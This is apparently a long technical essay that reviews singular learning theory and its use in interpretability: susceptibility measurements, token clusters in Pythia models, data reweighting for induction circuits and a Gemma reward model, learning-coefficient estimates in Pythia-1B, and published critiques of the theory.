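We can write this table as the sum of a shared part, with 2 in every cell, and a contrast that adds 1 on one diagonal and subtracts 1 on the other. The squares of the table's entries add up to 20, with 16 from the shared part and 4 from the contrast. The contrast pairs the difference between word endings and repeated phrases with the difference between head A and head B.

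Baker and colleagues call their version of this analysis structural inference. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, legal opinions and scientific papers, and gave every head's column the same mean and spread. They then analysed each layer separately.

| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Main pattern in tokens | Main pattern in heads |
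|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | word endings, repeats and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | all heads respond alike |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | word endings against repeats | the induction circuit against the rest |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | closing brackets | includes heads known to help match brackets |

The second component is small, but it gives all five heads of the induction circuit one sign and the other eleven heads the opposite sign. If the signs were random, such a clean split would occur about once in 16,000 times. Baker and colleagues found the circuit in the same component in all four training runs they examined.

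But the decomposition did not explain what the circuit does. Researchers already knew which heads belonged to it, and they had already defined token patterns such as word endings and repeats. In a network that nobody had studied, the same analysis would produce two groups of heads and a list of tokens for someone to interpret.

Baker and colleagues interpret the first component as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. However, some of its size may come from how they define susceptibility. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of two averages. Baker and colleagues let every weight in the network move when they average ℓ − L, but only the head's own weights move in the other averages. This adds a term to the susceptibility, which is a number that depends only on the head times a number that depends only on the token, so its pattern across tokens is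 the same for every head. The term is largest for tokens whose loss rises most when the whole network is disturbed. These plausibly include word endings and repeated phrases, because the undisturbed network predicts them well.

Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with the effects of switching off a head, and found almost no correlation across individual tokens. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. It also means that the usual interpretability test confirms only the grouping of heads, not the individual values.

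### Clusters and spectroscopy

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They compare the method to spectroscopy, in which chemists infer the structure of a molecule from the frequencies of light it absorbs. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 datasets, 780,000 in total, and listed the susceptibilities of all the heads for each token. Each list is a vector, so each token becomes a point in a space with one dimension per head.

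They subtracted each token's average over heads, which removes the shared response that dominated the smaller model. They then linked each point to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many internal links and few links to other points. They found 510 clusters.

Different uses of one token sometimes fall into different clusters. An opening parenthesis is in one cluster when it begins the argument of a function, as in f(x), and in another when it labels an option in a multiple-choice question. Other clusters group different tokens, such as the letters h, u, y, o and w when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Gordon and colleagues argue that the separate clusters for parentheses indicate different computational mechanisms. But the two uses also differ in the text itself, so the clusters could reflect that difference even if the same heads handle both uses in much the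 same way.

Gordon and colleagues' theory makes this alternative plausible. We can arrange the true probabilities of the next token in a table, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and decompose it into patterns they call modes. One mode might distinguish sentence endings that lead to a new line from those that lead to a capitalised word. Apart from a constant, each token's susceptibility vector is a weighted sum of the network's responses to the modes, with weights that depend only on the data. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar vectors, whatever algorithm the network runs. A cluster is evidence that the network responds to a pattern, but two networks could form the same cluster with different algorithms.

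The results in larger models can be interpreted in the same two ways. The clusters from Pythia-14M are also coherent when the susceptibilities come from related models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas random groups of tokens are not. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the clusters are genuine. They probably are, but their persistence across models of different sizes suggests that they reflect the shared training data more than the mechanism of any one model. When the researchers searched the larger models for clusters from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 in each. They suspect that sampling and distance measurements both become noisier in larger models, and that responses to more modes blur the clusters.

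They compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. They counted a match when a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and much less active on tokens from other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. The features came from Pythia-70M, a model five times as large, because none were available for Pythia-14M. A match shows that the two methods group similar tokens, which supports the groupings but doesn't establish that either method has found a mechanism.

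The search for clusters doesn't use labels, but its results depend on settings such as the number of neighbours. The interpretations rely on descriptions that a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote and the researchers reviewed. The researchers also examined 30 random clusters and judged that in most of them a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens. A stricter check would ask people who had not seen the clusters to predict from the descriptions which new tokens belong to each cluster.

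### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

If the second component connects repeated phrases to the induction circuit, changing the weight of those tokens in training should change the circuit. Wang and Murfet tested this in *Patterning*. They used the 3-million-parameter model to score training tokens on the second component, then trained new networks with the same architecture. They multiplied the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 on tokens with strongly negative scores, most of which continued repeated phrases. Tokens with positive scores kept a weight of 1, and those in between had intermediate weights. They trained four networks for each setting.

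With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns were about ten times smaller than in the unmodified networks. With weights of 2 and 4, the circuit formed earlier. The unmodified networks usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Removing the tokens also affected responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

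This is good evidence that the second component identifies data that help to build the circuit. It is a weaker test of singular learning theory, because almost any theory of learning would predict that a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeats if it gets no credit for doing so. A researcher could also have found many of the same tokens by searching for repeated pairs. Wang and Murfet made other changes by eye, without calculating weights from susceptibilities. For example, they replaced long runs of spaces with single spaces and found that a distinctive group of space tokens lost its shape on their map of susceptibility vectors. The method would have a clearer advantage if it could identify the training data for a circuit that nobody could describe in advance.

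### From heads to benchmark scores

Susceptibilities can also track quantities other than the excess loss of a component. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* illustrates how much the choice of quantity matters. Its 15-million-parameter transformer learned to generate grids in which filled cells form a connected path from bottom to top. To make the data, the researchers filled cells with probability h, which varied between 0.35 and 0.6, and then discarded grids without such a path.

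The researchers measured how the loss responds to small changes in h. When they counted all the cells, the susceptibility was negative below about h = 0.475, the average in the training data, and positive above it. They interpret this to mean that the network is best adapted to typical grids. When they counted only the contribution of cells that had to be filled to complete a path, the susceptibility was positive at every h and larger for sparser grids. This second measurement, unlike the first, led them to predict that sparser grids would make paths easier to learn, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

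The largest application so far uses benchmark scores instead of network components. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) studied a 9-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's Gemma 2. A reward model learns to score a chatbot's answers from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Such models often favour long or heavily formatted answers. The researchers wanted to improve accuracy on a "hard" set of comparisons, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, even if accuracy fell somewhat on an "easy" set, in which the better answer has the more elaborate style.

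They estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs would affect the losses on the easy, hard and style-matched comparisons, calculated new weights for the pairs, and retrained the model. These are the averages over five runs:

| Comparisons | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Style matched | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

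Reweighting the pairs by length alone performed far worse. The calculated weights also helped the researchers diagnose a side effect, a fall of 44 percentage points in accuracy on easy questions where the model should have accepted an answer. They traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Restoring the original weights of these pairs and retraining recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

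Without recalculation, the weights raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by 16.0 points on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points on one with 27 billion. On Llama 3.1, a model from a different family, they raised it by only 2.8 points. The transfer within the Gemma family makes the method more practical, because the original susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours to compute on high-end chips. The researchers also see this transfer as a sign that the weights capture something about the data and not just about one model.

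This success is only partly due to the theory. The formula holds only for small changes, but the requested changes were about as large as the losses themselves, and the researchers tuned the strength and direction by trial. They also used the same benchmark to set the target and measure the main result. Most importantly, they tracked benchmark losses, so the experiment shows that susceptibilities can guide the choice of data but doesn't link any mechanism to local geometry.

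### A neighbourhood of finite size

A susceptibility, unlike a germ, depends on the size of a neighbourhood that the researcher chooses. In the one-weight example, χ is proportional to s², the square of the variance of the sampled values. Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and a pull of strength 300 towards the trained parameters. With these settings, the loss restricts the walk more than the pull does only in directions where the loss's second derivative exceeds 10. In much flatter directions, each weight moves by about 0.06 regardless of the loss.

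The neighbourhood may not be small. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that standard settings move each weight by several times its typical size and change the model's predictions.

Susceptibilities also depend on the units of the weights. Suppose we replace v with 2u in the one-weight example, and the pull keeps the variance of u at s. The model still contains the same functions, and its germ is the same up to a smooth change of coordinates, but χ becomes 16 times as large. Giving every head's column the same spread corrects for this when a head has one weight, but not when it has many weights that are rescaled by different amounts.

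A finite neighbourhood has advantages too. With a = b = t and c = 1 − t², the network that predicts (c + ab)x switches gradually from its direct route to its two-step route as t grows, but the exact refined coefficient of a jumps as soon as t leaves zero. If only a moves, with variance s, and the inputs have an average square of 1, the susceptibility of a to the input x is

χ = 2t⁴(1 − x²)s².

This grows smoothly from zero as the two-step route takes over, so it follows the gradual change in mechanism better than the exact coefficient does. But if we rescale the column for a to a standard spread, the factor t⁴ disappears and the jump returns.

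These experiments neither confirm nor refute the claim that structure and germs determine each other, because susceptibilities are not properties of the germ. They also mostly compare heads or tokens within one network, while both kinds of supervenience concern differences between solutions. The experiments do support the heuristic reading, and the best evidence for it is the induction circuit, which appeared in the same component in four training runs and responded to reweighting as predicted.

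The heuristic reading also requires geometry to predict structure better than simpler measurements do. Gordon and colleagues mention a simpler method, which clusters tokens by the gradients of their losses and needs no random walk, but they compare their own method numerically only with sparse autoencoders. Comparing how well the two clustering methods predict which tokens' losses rise when particular heads are switched off would show whether sampling the neighbourhood is worth the extra computation.

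## Whether singular points matter or only flat directions

Most of the evidence so far concerns flat directions, which don't require singular points. So a sceptic can accept that geometry is related to mechanism and still doubt that singular points, which gave the theory its name, help explain the relationship.

### When counting directions is enough

Where the set of optimal parameters is smooth and the loss curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to it, λ is half the number of independent perpendicular directions. Second derivatives are therefore enough to calculate λ.

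Several of the clearest results are of this kind, including the values of λ for the polygons in the toy model of superposition and for the two mechanisms in the gate network.

Other losses don't fit this count. In the table, all values are for the origin unless the heading gives another place.

| K | Optimal set | Half the number of curved directions | λ | λ at nearby optimal points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
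| (u + v)² | a line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | a point | 0 | 1/4 | – |
| a²b² | two crossing lines | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (x² − y³)² | a cusp | 0 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| x²y² + y²z² + z²x² | three lines that meet | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |

The loss w⁴ shows that λ can depend on more than curvature even when the optimal set has no singular point. The cusp and the three lines are the only examples in which a singular point has a lower λ than the smooth points around it. Where two lines cross, only the multiplicity changes.

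Ji and colleagues prove a version of the counting rule for single components of a network. Their "response map" takes a component's parameters to the network's output log-odds on a fixed set of inputs. They measure excess loss against the trained network's own predictions, so near the trained parameters it is comparable to the squared size of the change in these log-odds. The rank of the map's Jacobian is the number of independent ways small parameter changes alter the log-odds. If this rank is constant near the trained parameters, λ is half the rank.

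The same map connects geometry to interventions. Changing a component's weights has exactly the same effect on the output as keeping the weights fixed and replacing the component's activations with those the new weights would produce.

If the response map is analytic, its rank takes its highest value everywhere except on a set of zero volume, so the constant-rank condition holds almost everywhere. A trained network can end up in that set only if something in training drives it there, such as a penalty that shrinks a neuron's weights to zero.

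Freezing weights can also create exceptions. The loss (y + x²)² has λ = 1/2 at every solution, but freezing y at 0 reduces the loss to x⁴ and lowers λ to 1/4. So a surprisingly low coefficient for one component may come from the choice of which weights to freeze.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues then tested how much of the geometry of a real language model is curvature. They used Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters and 154 public training checkpoints. Each of its 16 layers has eight attention heads and one feedforward block, for a total of 144 components.

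The task was to close nested brackets of four types. The final model's top prediction is the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

The researchers first found the circuit without using geometry. They used interventions to assign roles to 26 components that encode the brackets, track which ones are open, and produce the answer. Removing a 24-dimensional subspace that represents the open brackets reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it near 60%.

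They then examined small changes to one component at a time, staying where the model's predictions hardly changed. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the estimate of λ would be

q = ½ · Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

Here μᵢ are the curvatures in the component's principal directions, r is the allowed displacement relative to the weights' typical size, and τ is the factor that multiplies the loss in the sampling distribution. A direction contributes almost 1/2 if τr²μᵢ is large and almost 0 if it is small.

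At τr² = 10,000, correcting for quartic terms changed the quadratic estimate by a median of 0.032%, and by less than 0.33% in 90% of cases. Curvature therefore accounts for nearly all of the estimate in this region.

But the region is small, since r was 0.0125 and the weights moved by only about 1% of their typical size. A direction in which the loss grows as c·w⁴ contributes its full 1/4 only if τr⁴c is well above 1. Here τr⁴ was about 1.6, so a direction with c far below 1 would contribute almost nothing. The result rules out strong quartic directions near the trained parameters, but not large numbers of weak ones.

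The estimate also never levelled off. It grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in τr² up to a million, and faster after that, because weaker and weaker curvatures contributed to it. If it were measuring a learning coefficient, it should have stayed level over some range of τr². The experiment therefore didn't determine λ for any component, whether as half a rank or as some other value.

### Does curvature follow the circuit?

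Ji and colleagues compared each component's total curvature with its causal effect, which they measured by setting the component's output to zero and recording how much the model's predictions changed. Changes in the two quantities between neighbouring checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51, after adjusting for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step.

Most of this agreement is shared across the model rather than specific to individual components. Pairing a component's curvature with the median causal effect of all components, instead of its own effect, still gave a correlation of 0.50. Pairing it with the effect of one randomly chosen other component gave 0.26.

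A different measurement, the curvature as one scales a component's output up or down, tracked that component's causal effect almost perfectly (0.97). This agreement is much less surprising, because scaling an output down slightly is a mild version of removing it.

At the final checkpoint, the estimates ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as their causal effects did, with a correlation of 0.64 on the synthetic sample. The correlation was 0.16 on brackets in natural text, but that sample had 177 scored brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one, and the researchers hadn't identified the circuit for natural text. The correlations also depended on the units. They were 0.86 on the synthetic sample and 0.56 on the natural one when the researchers allowed every weight the same absolute displacement.

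The eight heads in the first layer had a joint estimate of 3.90, which is 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates, 4.14. The gap is probably real, because it is 5.7 times a cautious bound on the sampling error. But the joint estimate would also be below the sum under a quadratic loss whenever the heads' effects overlap, so the gap is not evidence of a singular point.

There was also a weak signal beyond curvature. For 43 pairs of components in the circuit, a measure of how one component changes the network's response to the other had a correlation of about 0.15 with the extra effect of removing both. For control pairs it was 0.05. Even this needn't involve anything singular. Ji and colleagues give the example

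K = log cosh a + log cosh b + log cosh(κab)

where κ sets how strongly two parts interact. Near the origin this is the same bowl for every κ, with λ = 1. Yet removing both parts (a = b = −1) has an extra effect of log cosh κ, which can be as large as we like.

Results from one model on one artificial task can show that a measurement is possible and that curvature is sometimes enough, but not that curvature is enough in general. The drop on natural text is a reason to expect different results elsewhere.

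### Samplers that stray from the trained weights

The usual LLC estimator has a more basic problem at this scale. Ji and colleagues ran it with standard settings on five components and the full model, at four checkpoints each. None of the 48 runs stayed in the region where predictions are preserved, and the weights typically ended about three times their own size away from where they started. When the pull toward the starting weights was strong enough to keep a run in that region, the loss hardly influenced the samples.

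Nearly all of these estimates were negative, which is impossible for a learning coefficient. The estimator is meant to start from a minimum of the loss. A language model isn't at a minimum on a small batch of bracket strings, so the walk partly retrained it and reached lower losses.

In another set of runs with a weaker pull, the full model's average loss rose from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing uniformly among its 50,304 tokens would give 10.83, so the sampled models predicted only slightly better than chance on average. The estimates from these runs still tracked the development of an internal signal for the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with an adjusted correlation of 0.46, while none of the strictly local measurements did. These estimates may therefore be useful for studying training, but they don't measure geometry near a solution.

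### Erdil's counting argument

Ege Erdil raised a different objection in *My impression of singular learning theory* (2023). A computer can store only finitely many parameter settings. Suppose noisy gradient descent visits each setting with a frequency proportional to exp(−βL), the Boltzmann factor. Then the probability of learning a function is proportional to this factor times the number of settings that compute it. That number already includes any effect of geometry, and Erdil could not see what new predictions about neural networks the theory of singular points adds.

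Erdil also pointed out that engineers keep reducing the numerical precision of networks. If generalisation depended on the loss being smooth at tiny scales, lower precision should have harmed it. This is a good argument against relying on the limit where ε goes to zero, but it doesn't apply to flat directions, which extend much further than a rounding step.

A commenter replied with the example of a model that predicts abx when the right answer is zero. Its optimal parameters form a cross, where a or b is zero. All the points on the cross compute the same function, so counting the parameter settings for each function can't predict where on the cross training will end. Erdil answered that counting on a coarse grid does include the extra near-optimal settings around the crossing, and asked why anyone needs to know which parameters are likely if the function is the same.

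For generalisation, this is a fair question. But anyone who wants to know which mechanism a network uses needs exactly that information.

We can calculate how strongly a Bayesian learner favors the crossing. If a and b range from −1 to 1, the central square where neither exceeds 0.1 in size contains 10% of the length of each line. At ε = 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to about a million examples, the square contains 42% of the near-optimal parameters. This share approaches 100% as ε shrinks to zero, but reaching 90% would require an ε of about 10⁻³⁹, which corresponds to about 10³⁹ examples, far more than any realistic dataset contains.

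The Boltzmann assumption has problems of its own. Other commenters noted that the noise in gradient descent varies across parameter space, which changes where the parameters settle. Erdil used the assumption to derive a learning rate for language models and called the result "a pretty bad prediction". For a model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens in batches of a million, the formula gives a learning rate around 100,000, whereas typical learning rates are far below 1.

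### Skalse on generalisation

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. Classical theory already explains why learners generalise with unlimited data, so the puzzle is why networks do so with little data. Skalse thinks the answer lies in how parameters map to functions, which singular learning theory leaves open. If most parameter settings compute simple functions, a learner that picks almost any setting that fits the data will tend to generalise.

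Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The constant f(x) = 1 seems the simplest fit, but according to Skalse x⁴ has the lower λ, so the learner is biased toward the wrong function.

The example doesn't work as stated. With a single input, changing θ₁ always changes the prediction, so λ = 1/2 at every solution. With five or more different inputs, the loss is comparable to the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each squared error adds 1/2 to λ, whether or not its coefficient has to be zero, so both functions have λ = 5/2.

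The functions differ in multiplicity, m, because the points where a product is zero form crossing surfaces, whereas those where it is 1 form a smooth surface. By the sum rule, m can reach 11 for the constant but only 7 for x⁴. So singular points matter here and favour the simpler function, though only by a power of log n.

The general criticism survives because other parametrisations, such as Lau and colleagues' contrived model with a random lookup table, do give complicated functions a low λ. Daniel Murfet accepted this point in his reply. He thinks the theory is close to explaining how models with too many parameters can generalise at all, but far from explaining why neural networks actually do. Skalse thinks that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but regards this as an extra assumption that the theory doesn't supply.

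Murfet also warned against treating λ as the size of a region. A region's volume affects only the constant term in the free energy, while λ measures how much harder it gets to improve a solution that is already nearly right. Suppose region A now has 1,000 times the posterior weight of region B, but its λ is 1/4 higher. B matches A's weight only after the data has grown by a factor of 10¹². If the difference in λ is 250, 3% more data is enough. So a single singular point that lowers λ by a fraction hardly matters in practice, but a thousand independent ones could matter a great deal.

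Skalse also suggested that a crossing may attract the posterior only if the loss is analytic, which the loss of a ReLU network isn't. For example, the non-analytic loss min(|a|, |b|)² is zero on the same cross as a²b², but the central square contains only 10% of its near-optimal parameters, no more than the square's share of the lines. This weakens the general claim that the posterior gathers at crossings. But crossings in networks often arise because one layer's weights multiply another's, which gives losses like a²b² even when the neurons are ReLUs.

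### Too many parameters for the limit

The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* doubts that large networks ever have enough data for the theory's formulas to be accurate. It adds that almost any small change to the loss removes exact singularities.

One of the essay's examples approximates a trained weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. The theory gives a low λ if some of the matrix's singular values (its strengths in different directions) are exactly zero. In real networks, most of these values fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−0.4) for the i-th largest. The 100th and 101st then differ by only 0.4%, so there is no natural cutoff below which to count the values as zero. The essay concludes that treating the small ones as zero anyway doesn't give even the right power law for the free energy.

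Its other example is modular addition with squared error. A calculation borrowed from physics predicts that each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from one fixed distribution, and experimental results match this prediction. The main term in the free energy then comes from all the neurons together rather than from the neighbourhood of any one solution.

The essay treats measuring LLCs and susceptibilities as valuable, but interprets both as thermodynamic quantities, like heat capacity, that make sense whether or not a singularity is nearby.

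Murfet answers that only experiments can settle whether the limit is a good guide. In the thread under Skalse's post, he cited the toy model of superposition, where the free energy formula worked well with several hundred examples. This result supports the formula but not the claim that singular points matter, because the values of λ in that model were half the number of curved directions.

### A cost between zero and one half

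Murfet gave a better reason to look beyond curvature in *Simple versus Short* (2024), which concerns programs whose symbols a machine may misread. If a program can recover from one misreading of a symbol but not two, the loss grows as w⁴, where w is the probability of a misreading. The symbol then adds 1/4 to λ instead of up to 1/2.

Curvature can't distinguish this symbol from an unused one, because the second derivative is zero for both. The difference matters to a programmer, who can delete the unused symbol but not this one. A Bayesian learner would also prefer a protected symbol to an unprotected one, so a low λ reflects more than a short program. Murfet notes that nobody knows whether neural network training has the same bias, and suggests looking at backup heads, which take over when another attention head is removed.

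Strictly, this is higher-order flatness rather than a singular point, because w = 0 is an isolated solution. A singular point does appear in the small Turing machine that accepts provisionally. Three of its errors are harmful only in pairs, so the solutions form the three meeting lines in the table. These errors add 3/4 to λ at the program, but 1 at solutions where one of them has a fixed nonzero probability.

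### What would show singular points at work

The simplest way to test whether anything beyond curvature matters is to estimate λ twice, once with the real loss and once with its quadratic approximation, as the tolerance shrinks. If the two estimates level off at different values, higher-order terms are contributing to λ. A small tanh network with duplicate neurons is a good first test case, because the quadratic estimate should settle at 1 and the full one at 5/4.

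This would still not show that singular points matter. Showing that would require either a lower coefficient at a crossing or cusp than at neighbouring solutions with the same outputs, or training runs that end near such points more often than their share of the optimal set predicts. Researchers could compare a²b² with the control loss whose crossing has no extra attraction. The result would be relevant to algorithms only if solutions near the singular point also used a different mechanism from those further away.

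If backup heads in a language model formed an exact crossing, the loss would behave like x²y². It would stay constant when any one head varied alone but change when several varied together.

At step 32,000, the first-layer heads in Pythia-1B appeared to back each other up. Removing all eight reduced the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. This redundancy did not appear in the local geometry, however. The eight separate estimates added up to 1.84 and the joint estimate was 1.80, almost exactly what one would expect from heads that don't back each other up.
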